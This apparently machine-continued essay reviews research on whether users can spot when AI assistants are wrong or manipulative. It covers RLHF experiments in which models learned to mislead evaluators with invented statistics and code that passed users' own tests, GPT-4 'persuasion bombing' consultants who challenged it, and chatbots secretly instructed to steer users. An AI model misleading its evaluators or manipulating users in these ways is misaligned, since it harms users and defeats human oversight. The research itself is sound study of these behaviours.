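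Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as when "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In these cases, readers' estimates tracked accuracy better. Confident wording can therefore be a valid cue if a developer makes it match the model's confidence. Users can't easily tell whether a developer has done this, and developers that train on human ratings have some incentive not to, since raters score hedged answers lower. The better estimates didn't help participants in the multiple-choice experiments choose the right option more often, probably because they knew too little about the subject to replace an answer they doubted.

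Long answers may deserve slightly more trust than short ones in some settings, though a reader annoyed by long replies could easily assume the opposite. Ibrahim and colleagues found that error rates fell by about 0.32 points for every extra 100 characters, and that the warm models' replies were shorter on average than the original models'. But a reply may be long because it shows its working, repeats itself or argues a case. The persuasive conversations suggest that replies that argue a case need more careful checking.

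### Stock phrases

Frequent users probably find wording like "This isn't just X, it's Y" the easiest to spot and the most tiresome to read, but nobody seems to have shown that it is more common in wrong answers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on such habits up to October 2026 and defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with little connection to the purpose of the particular reply. The main studies it compares measure vocabulary, variety of style, warmth and agreement. None tests whether answers with more tics are wrong more often. Counting tics doesn't measure sycophancy either, since an assistant can endorse a false belief in one plain sentence.

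A stock phrase that appears in almost every answer would be a poor cue to errors, even if it had once been associated with them. AI may also be making other signs of quality less useful. Wu and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which AI rewriting reduced the variation in complexity between texts by 21–50%. Clumsy prose may once have helped teachers and editors spot careless thinking, but a careless writer can now use AI to tidy the prose.

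Developers can also remove a tic without announcing a new model. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi began serving a less repetitive version of its MiMo model under the same name in its developer service.

Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest assistants. This matters for warmth and agreement too, because most of the numbers come from older models and a model's ranking can depend on the test. In one study they cite, ten models faced growing pressure from users in medical conversations, and their ranking differed from the one in an earlier test of whether models give in to objections.

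### When checking is the job

Professional checkers have more time, more knowledge and a reason to be careful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on whether training can produce answers that fool them. The researchers trained small models to score well on a reward meant to stand in for human judgement, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

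In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the model's choice and its argument for it. In the other, 10 students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The readers judged models trained in two ways, one with rewards based on judgements of similar answers and the other with rewards based on the general preferences of visitors to a public site for comparing models.

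| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgements mistaken, before | All judgements mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. In the first row, readers judged the trained model's answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they hadn't become lazier.

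After the training, wrong answers no longer showed the signs that checkers had depended on. Before, an argument might defend answer A but then recommend B, and readers noticed. Now the model kept to one answer and supported it with invented statistics or selected quotations. Faulty programs had often failed the first test a student tried, but after the training some passed all three to five of the student's tests and still failed the full set. The new programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on their tests.

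Self-contradiction is much better evidence of error than a compliment, because two incompatible claims can't both be true. But once the model had learned to avoid contradicting itself, the absence of contradictions became weaker evidence that an answer was accurate. The experiment suggests that training against a rater can make even sensible cues less reliable.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to ordinary assistants. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reading model received only the start of each passage during training. In about 86–88% of cases, this didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Under these conditions, training could make the model's answers more convincing but not more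 accurate.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the older model may have contributed to the original result. They didn't repeat the other reading experiment or any of the human judgements. The programming task had a milder truncation problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short.

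These faults weaken the claim that normal training makes models more misleading, but the evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. The faulty set-up may also resemble some real ones. Someone who rates an answer about tax law without knowing any tax law is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the passage. Training on such ratings would be most likely to produce convincing errors on questions that raters can't check, and users probably can't check those either.

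### Questioning the assistant

A checker who doubts an answer will often ask the assistant to justify it. Kellogg, Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants did this. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The larger number may include consultants who never challenged the model.

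When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it harder. It first added statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* describes users receiving large amounts of data they hadn't asked for. If the consultants persisted, the model apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its partnership with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

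The consultants were trying to get evidence about the answer, and the model gave them more rhetoric. The extra statistics are the most worrying part, because large numbers of claims are so persuasive. A consultant might discount an apology or a compliment but take a new table of figures as the check they had asked for.

It is less clear that this escalation is a sign of error. Counting tactics shows how the model argued, but to establish cue validity, researchers would also have to compare how hard it argued when its recommendation was right and when it was wrong. An assistant that had given a good recommendation should defend it with evidence too. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the brand task had a correct answer and says that a business student might defend a recommendation in the same way. He also notes that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4.

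Assistants sometimes back down when challenged. GPT-4.5 often did so on the sourdough question, and sycophantic models sometimes abandon correct answers because a user objects. So neither a concession nor a firm defence is good evidence of who was right. Whether the reply addresses the specific objection is a more useful sign. If a consultant asks why the forecast ignores the cost of closing shops and gets a page about brand loyalty, the objection is still unanswered. The recommendation may still be right, but the consultant now knows to check that cost outside the conversation.

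### Where to look first

Agreement with a view the user has just stated deserves attention, with or without praise. An assistant's tendency to please is most likely to affect the content when the user asks for a correction, and warm models did worst when users brought a mistaken belief. Many specific claims on one side of an argument also deserve attention, particularly if they come in response to a challenge. Nobody can check 25 claims, so the sensible reaction is to check the two or three that the conclusion depends on.

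A generally warm manner is a weaker reason to be careful, and the evidence about it conflicts. It might be a reason to choose a different assistant for medical questions, but if an assistant is warm to everybody, its warmth can't help much in telling its accurate answers from its inaccurate ones. A confident tone is worth ignoring unless there is evidence that the assistant hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Length alone is also a poor guide to accuracy.

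People find stock phrases and routine compliments irritating, but no one has yet shown that they indicate how accurate an answer is. A checker who focuses on the answers that sound most like AI may feel vigilant but find no more errors than one who picks answers at random.

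## Whether warnings about tactics change what users do

Software that monitors a conversation and points out persuasion tactics as they occur might help users who can't judge an answer by its style. Two experiments from 2026 tested such warnings on people talking with manipulative chatbots. In one, the warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice. In the other, the warnings changed people's choices but didn't make them better at identifying the manipulation.

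### Labels inside a chat

After interviewing people about an early version of DISARM, their interface for labelling manipulation, Smith and colleagues tested it on 488 American adults. Participants rated how true statements were on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked a chatbot for advice on a related topic. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful view. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

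About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic's name and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants without labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view on average, and those with labels moved 3.3 points. The table shows some of their ratings of the chatbot and its advice.

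| Rating out of 7 | Without labels | With labels | Difference in standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| Its advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
| It is capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

The labels lowered participants' opinion of the chatbot's morality more than their intention to follow its advice. That intention fell about as much as their opinion of the chatbot's competence, which may matter more than morality to someone deciding whether to act on advice.

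All of these measures, including the change in belief, are self-reports. Some participants who had just read several warnings may have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had swayed them. The labels also didn't make participants less confident. Confidence in their final ratings rose by about 11 points out of 100 in both groups.

In the labelled group, 40.5% of participants' messages went along with the chatbot, 28.4% disputed what it had said and only 4.6% challenged its motives. People who went along more often tended to move further towards its view (r = .28), though people who are easy to persuade probably also argue less.

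### An interface that knew the answer

DISARM's labels were more accurate than a commercial product's could be, because the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (κ = 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels barely matched theirs (κ = 0.01 to 0.11). A version of DISARM for ordinary assistants would therefore need a much better detector.

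Every participant also met a manipulative chatbot, so those who distrusted everything it said would have done as well as those who spotted each tactic. The experiment measured how often people caught manipulation (hits) but not how often they distrusted honest advice (false alarms). To test whether labels improve discernment, researchers would have to show some people the same notice beside an honest chatbot and measure how much of its good advice they rejected.

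Slight evidence suggests that the labels encouraged wider distrust. By the end, when everyone had learned about the hidden aim, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. But belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7 in the labelled group, and only from 4.60 to 4.54 in the other group.

### Warnings at the moment of choice

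In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model to detect manipulation, so their warnings didn't depend on access to the chatbot's plans. An animated dog sat beside the chat and barked when the model detected a *dark pattern*, a technique for steering people against their interests. A message then appeared with the name of the suspected pattern and a question meant to make the user think again.

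The researchers had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris and research a presentation about social media, with GPT-4o as the assistant. At ten scripted points, the assistant used a dark pattern just before the participant made a choice. At one of these, it praised one hotel warmly and described another in a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had lower Google ratings.

Participants could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern. The table shows how often each group of 30 people followed the assistant's steering and how often they flagged it.

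| Group | Steered choices followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The median participant in every group flagged nothing. Yet people who received immediate warnings they could dismiss followed the assistant 18 percentage points less often than people without help, and 13% of them chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help.

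No other group differed clearly from the group that got no help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that immediate warnings would work best if people had to write a reply before continuing. They suggest that composing a reply may use up attention people need to examine the message, but they didn't measure attention.

With only 30 people in each group, the study was too small to show that the other methods fail. The briefings reduced compliance by about 12 points, two-thirds as much as the immediate warnings did, but the reduction wasn't quite statistically significant (p = .07). Other researchers disagree about how well such advance "inoculation" works. The two kinds of immediate warning didn't differ significantly either, so the main argument against requiring a reply is that it takes effort and has no proven added benefit.

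### Following a suggestion isn't always a mistake

The hotel choice had a fairly clear wrong answer, but most of the other choices didn't. In the sycophantic messages, the assistant complimented the participant's taste or instincts and then made a suggestion. Across all five groups, participants flagged 4.0% of these messages and followed 77.0% of the suggestions, a higher rate of following than for any other pattern.

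Flattery may therefore be both hard to notice and persuasive. But nobody saw the same suggestions without the compliment, so people may have accepted them because they were reasonable. In that case, a warning that made people reject them would have done harm.

The same problem affects the messages in which the assistant claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread. People flagged these most often (14.0%) but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions. A suggestion can be good even if the experience is invented, so participants who flagged the message and accepted the suggestion may have discounted only the claimed experience.

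The conversations also included choices without scripted manipulation, but the compliance figures cover only those with it. As with DISARM, it is therefore unclear whether the warnings also made people reject good suggestions.

### Resisting without recognising

People who received the dismissable warnings resisted dark patterns more than people without help, but showed no more sign of recognizing them. They flagged about as few messages, and afterwards they didn't rate dark patterns as more present (3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.51).

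The way the researchers measured recognition may be part of the explanation. People have little reason to flag a message that a barking dog has just flagged. The groups without a briefing also hadn't read the definitions of the five patterns. But neither point fully explains why the warned group didn't report more manipulation at the end.

Alternatively, the warning may simply have made people look at the choice again. Someone who compares the two hotels' prices and ratings can pick the better one without forming any view of the assistant's motives. In that case, a message such as "check this before you choose" might work as well as one that names a tactic. Neither experiment compared these two kinds of message, so they show that warnings can change behaviour but not that naming the tactic causes the change.

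### Following advice after a warning

People can also know about an adviser's motive and still follow the advice. Studies of this long predate AI assistants and mostly concern conflicts of interest, such as a broker earning commission on a fund. The usual remedy is to make the adviser disclose the conflict, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse.

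In one experiment, students estimated the value of the coins in six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, after reading a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. The students earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. For some of the advisers who earned more from high estimates, a note in large type disclosed that incentive.

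The jars contained $18.16 on average. According to Cain's dissertation, advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested an average of $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $20.16, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested $24.16. Disclosure therefore raised the average overstatement from $2 to $6.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected estimators to apply. Disclosure may also have eased their consciences, since people in a later study thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a disclosure. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who had received no warning.

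DISARM gave its chatbot the same instructions with and without labels, so the experiment couldn't show whether an adviser would exaggerate in response to the labels. An assistant has no conscience for a label to ease, but a company could adapt its assistant to keep persuading people who see warnings.

The estimators' problem applies more directly to users of assistants. Knowing that advice is too high doesn't tell anyone how far to lower it. Cain also describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. They first considered a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to get an artificially high or low answer. The figure strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings had no detectable effect.

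### When disclosure becomes a request

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people may follow bad advice more often after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest. They paired strangers as advisers and choosers. Each chooser read a list of the prizes for two dice and the adviser's recommendation, then picked one die to roll. Die A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a preliminary test preferred it. But many advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B, and some of them had to disclose this in writing.

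The table shows how many choosers picked die B after their adviser recommended it.

| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed | Researchers disclosed privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes, 240 people | 53% | 81% | – |
| Larger prizes, 124 people | 36% | 82% | – |
| Small prizes, 144 people | – | 84% | 52% |

In the first two experiments, choosers had less trust in advisers who disclosed their interest than in those who didn't. But they also felt more pressure to help the advisers who disclosed, and more discomfort about refusing. They had learned from the disclosure that refusing would deprive the person in front of them of a prize.

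When the researchers disclosed the conflict privately, choosers trusted the adviser about as little but followed the recommendation much less often. The information was the same, so social pressure probably explains most of the difference. *Insinuation Anxiety*, a later paper by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, identifies another source of pressure, the worry that rejecting the advice will imply that one thinks the adviser is biased. This worry also lessens when someone else discloses the conflict.

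Most users can ignore an assistant's advice without worrying about its feelings or income, so this kind of pressure should usually be weak. It could be stronger with a companion chatbot that someone regards as a friend. The results also favour warnings from separate software over an assistant's own admission that it might be biased.

### When people do discount a disclosed conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes makes people more skeptical and sometimes backfires. In *Disclosures About Disclosures*, people read an email from an insurance agent recommending a policy. They discounted the recommendation when the agent disclosed a higher commission on that policy, and discounted it further when the email added that the law required the disclosure. But Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that a blogger's disclosure could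 make the blogger seem more expert and therefore more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. DISARM came close to this by highlighting the manipulative phrases and naming the hidden aim. Its effect on belief may therefore be larger than most real warnings could achieve, especially when an assistant's bias comes from its training rather than from a secret goal someone gave it.

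The studies also suggest that a warning works better when people have something else to rely on. The estimators had only a glimpse of a jar, whereas DISARM's participants could return to their initial opinions, and the travellers could choose another hotel and look up its ratings. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. Even then, disclosure seemed to work only if the bias was obvious, both advisers' interests were disclosed and people received the two pieces of advice together.

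Warnings about tactics would be of limited help to someone asking about an unfamiliar subject. A user who reads "this reply uses flattery" beside an answer about tax still doesn't know the right answer. The warning would be more useful with a link to the official rules.

### Training before use

Another approach is to teach people about persuasion before they use an assistant. *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes two online lessons about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, each about 25 minutes long. One, taken by 36 students, explained why people treat machines as human and how this can influence them. In the other, 34 students learned about particular design features, such as praise that prolongs a conversation, and worked out ways to resist them.

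Students answered the same questions before and after their lesson. The table shows their average ratings from 1 to 5.

| What students rated | Lesson on human-like machines, before | After | Lesson on resisting persuasion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness that assistants try to persuade and sell | 2.75 | 3.21 | 2.98 | 3.73 |
| Trust in assistants with private information | 2.29 | 1.96 | 2.35 | 1.92 |
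| Own ability to recognise persuasion | 3.31 | 3.08 | 3.00 | 3.44 |
| Own ability to resist it | 3.31 | 3.19 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Own ability to avoid it | 3.42 | 3.00 | 3.62 | 3.35 |

Both lessons made students more aware of persuasion and less trusting. Neither made them feel more able to resist it, and after the lesson on human-like machines they felt less able to avoid it. Markus and colleagues see this loss of confidence as a possible "aha" moment. The students' lower confidence could well be realistic, since that lesson described unconscious influences without teaching them how to counter them.

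The study provides only weak evidence about behaviour. It had no control group, so some of the change may have come from students answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers did not test whether students resisted an assistant afterwards, and most of the students rarely used one. Still, even by their own account, the students became more knowledgeable and suspicious but no better able to resist.

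### When warnings become routine

The chatbot experiments each took less than an hour, but people use assistants for months or years. People tend to respond less to computer security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, an effect called *habituation*. According to research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, varying a warning's appearance can slow this decline. People are also more likely to ignore a warning that interrupts a task than one that appears at a quieter moment.

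Smith and colleagues' interviewees thought that repeated warnings could become a burden, so DISARM interrupted people only once, then relied on tags they could ignore. But Smith and colleagues tested DISARM in a single conversation and acknowledge that its effect might fade. AI Watchdog gave about 13 warnings per person in the group that could dismiss them. That is a lot for two short conversations, but too few to tell whether people would still pay attention after a month.

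Users may also ignore warnings because many of them are wrong. In the same group, AI Watchdog's detector caught an average of 8.7 of the 10 scripted patterns but also flagged 4.1 of the other 18 messages. Some of those flags may have been justified, but when two researchers checked a sample of such messages, each found a dark pattern in only 2%.

About a third of the alarms were therefore probably false, even though more than a third of the messages were manipulative by design. Suppose only 50 of an ordinary assistant's next 1,000 messages contained a dark pattern and the detector performed as it did in the experiment. It would give about 44 correct alarms and 215 false ones. If a user stopped responding to the dog, about five of every six alarms they ignored would be false.

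## Better discernment or general suspicion

Neither experiment on warnings measured how much good advice the warned participants rejected. Psychologists who study false news have much more evidence on this problem. They have trained tens of thousands of people to spot manipulative techniques, and they disagree about whether the training makes people better judges of news or just more suspicious of it.

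Training called *inoculation* or *prebunking* gives people a weak dose of manipulation, which, like a vaccine, is meant to prepare them to resist a stronger one later. In *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, players try to gain followers by spreading false stories. They learn six manipulation techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonating people. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19 that teaches three techniques. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) used five short videos instead.

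Someone who has learned to notice an assistant's flattery is in much the same position as someone who has played *Bad News*. Both can recognise a way of writing, but they still have to work out whether it indicates anything about the truth of a claim.

### Counting the true headlines

Many evaluations of this training looked mainly at false news. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, and its two outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 42 studies, of which 31 measured belief in misinformation but only 12 measured how well people told it apart from real information. If researchers measured only belief in misinformation, training that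 made people disbelieve everything would look like a success.

Most people may not need to be more suspicious of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12), but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). Outside experiments, people see far more true news than false, so even a small rise in suspicion can lead them to reject a lot of true news.

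Rejecting true information can do serious harm. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argue in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that it is worse to reject the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines than to believe that 5G towers cause the disease.

### Two games, reanalysed

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the raw data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated how reliable or manipulative headlines were, from 1 to 7, before and after playing. The researchers measured discernment by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They measured suspicion separately, from −1 for someone who calls everything true to 1 for someone who calls everything false. The table shows some of the results.

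| Game and sample | Discernment before | After | Suspicion before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 people | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 people | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Control group in the same experiment, 102 people | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 people | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 54 people | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
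| *Go Viral!*, 1,771 people | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 people | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Control group in the same experiment, 235 people | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Suspicion rose clearly in all six groups that played one of the two games. Discernment changed much less, and some of the gains have explanations other than the games. In the smaller *Go Viral!* experiment, the control group improved almost as much as the players.

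The gain in the largest study may reflect the choice of headlines. The two true headlines were about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's exit from the European Union. People already rated these 6.10 out of 7 on average before playing, because they had heard the news many times, and the game was unlikely to make them doubt it. The false headlines were invented, such as one about a pay dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*, so opinions of them had more room to change.

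The experiment with 96 players used more obscure true headlines, such as one about a fall in television ratings for the Super Bowl. People gave true headlines the top rating only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the largest study. This time, the players became more suspicious of both true and false headlines, with no clear gain in discernment. The original paper reported results for only the 18 false headlines, not the three true ones, and called them "clear evidence in support of the intervention".

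Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's title is stronger than their results justify. Discernment rose by 0.01 to 0.03 in five of the six groups that played. Groups of 50 to 100 people are too small to distinguish a slight improvement from none, so a larger analysis could find a small benefit.

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a separate team (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in new data from 353 Canadian students. Playing the game made the students more suspicious but had little if any effect on discernment. The researchers point out that the game may have made posts seem less true, or may only have changed how the students used the rating scale.

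One study of 1,002 people in India found a clear gain in discernment after playing *Bad News* (d = 0.45). However, everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for about half of them. Average discernment was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 afterwards. Their sample was large enough to detect a fairly small improvement, though not a very small one.

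### Fact-checks, tips and news about fake news

Stafford also cites *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) as independent evidence that inoculation increases suspicion without improving discernment. But that study tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. It is evidence about how people react to being told that falsehoods are circulating, not about how they react to training to recognise manipulative techniques.

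Hoes and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Participants then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones on a scale from 1 to 4. Among Americans, a fact-check that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 points and in the true ones by 0.11. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in the false statements by 0.14 and in the true ones by 0.13, so it made people more suspicious in general but barely better at telling true from false.

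In the United States, only the fact-checks widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false statements. In Poland, the ordinary news coverage narrowed that gap, and in Hong Kong none of the methods had a significant effect. Hoes and colleagues also designed new versions of each method to avoid spreading distrust, but these did no better. All the effects in the United States had disappeared a week later.

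A fact-check corrects a particular claim, whereas a report that misinformation is common gives readers no way to tell which claims to doubt. That may be why the fact-checks had a better balance of effects. If so, telling users that "assistants flatter people" may improve their judgement less than showing them where an answer went wrong.

### The opposite verdict

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), the largest such analysis, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both inoculation games and videos improved discernment without making participants more suspicious overall.

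A sample of that size can reveal small gains in discernment that the earlier reanalysis would have missed. The two analyses are harder to reconcile on suspicion, which rose after every game in the table above. The videos and the additional experiments may explain the difference.

Stafford notes that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments won't remove it. Several of the researchers, including van der Linden and Lewandowsky, helped develop the training they were evaluating. The critical papers share authors too, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham wrote the first reanalysis and also worked on the Indian study. There are therefore fewer independent tests than the number of papers suggests, though this doesn't make either side wrong.

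The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches a different conclusion from Simchon and colleagues. It combines data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and compares several methods. The table gives results from its main analysis, which used 19,260 of those participants, with 95% intervals in brackets. Effects are in units of d′ and c.

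| Method | People who received it | Gain in discernment | Shift towards calling news false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy training | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Writing letters to elders | 1,458 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Prompts to consider accuracy | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
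| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

The shifts towards suspicion are small. After a shift of the size found for inoculation, the user who first rejected 10 of 20 wrong answers and 8 of 80 right ones would reject about 10.8 wrong answers and 9.6 right ones. With the gain in discernment found for financial incentives, the same user would also reject about 10.8 wrong answers, but only 6.7 right ones.

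The preprint is weaker evidence against inoculation than its total sample suggests. Only 729 people in the main analysis had received inoculation, according to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*. The researchers also treated the middle option on odd-numbered scales as missing data and excluded people who chose it. Experiments on *Bad News* typically use a seven-point scale, so this rule may have removed many of their participants. The evidence on media literacy training is firmer because it comes from about seven times as many people.

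Training can help people detect a particular kind of falsehood without making them more suspicious in general. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that people who had training focused on accuracy were slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action (d = 0.11). Their judgements of true statements, and of false statements that supported climate action, hardly changed.

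Pfänder and Altay, who belong to neither camp, have been working on another signal detection analysis. In their June 2025 presentation, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they thought it was still unclear whether such methods improve discernment or only increase suspicion. The results from Simchon and colleagues, which appeared later that year, strengthen the case for some improvement, at least on the group's own test materials.

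### When the technique gives the answer away

The same training may or may not appear to improve discernment, depending on the choice of headlines. Suppose a reader initially rejects 10 of 20 false headlines and 8 of 80 true ones. The reader then learns to distrust emotional language and rejects an extra 20 of every 100 headlines that use it.

| Headlines with emotional language | Extra false headlines rejected | Extra true headlines rejected | d′ (1.28 before training) |
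|---|---|---|---|
| All false ones, no true ones | 4 | 0 | 1.81 |
| 60% of false ones, 40% of true ones | 2.4 | 6.4 | 1.22 |
| 50% of both | 2 | 8 | 1.09 |

The reader has learned the same thing in every row, but discernment improves only in the first. With the 60% and 40% split, emotional language is more common in false headlines, but a reader who rejects headlines because of it gets no better at telling true from false.

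Many of the *Bad News* experiments used headlines similar to those in the first row. Researchers wrote false headlines to illustrate the techniques the game teaches and took the true ones from real news. This could explain some of the improvement Simchon and colleagues found. But it also counts against the game in the experiments where discernment barely improved, because those players had learned about the techniques used in the false headlines.

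*Bad News* teaches people to associate techniques such as polarisation with misinformation, but Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in a highly polarised way.

In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024), Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues tested whether training people to spot emotional manipulation also helps them tell true headlines from false ones. Across five studies with 7,286 participants, they used headlines based on real stories, some true and some false, and wrote versions with and without emotional manipulation. The training helped people spot the manipulation, but it didn't help them judge which headlines were true. Adding a prompt to think about accuracy improved those judgements because people then believed more of the true headlines.

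This is probably the most relevant result for assistant rhetoric, because learning to recognise an assistant's praise may affect accuracy as little as learning to recognise emotional headlines. The prompt seems to have made people consider a question the training had left out. Someone who has just noticed an assistant's flattery might also benefit from asking separately whether the answer is true.

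### Learning to see liars

Police investigators have long been trained to judge people by their manner. In *"He's guilty!"* (2002), Meissner and Kassin applied signal detection theory to earlier experiments on detecting lies and to new data from investigators. Training and experience made people more likely to call a speaker deceitful but did not make them more accurate.

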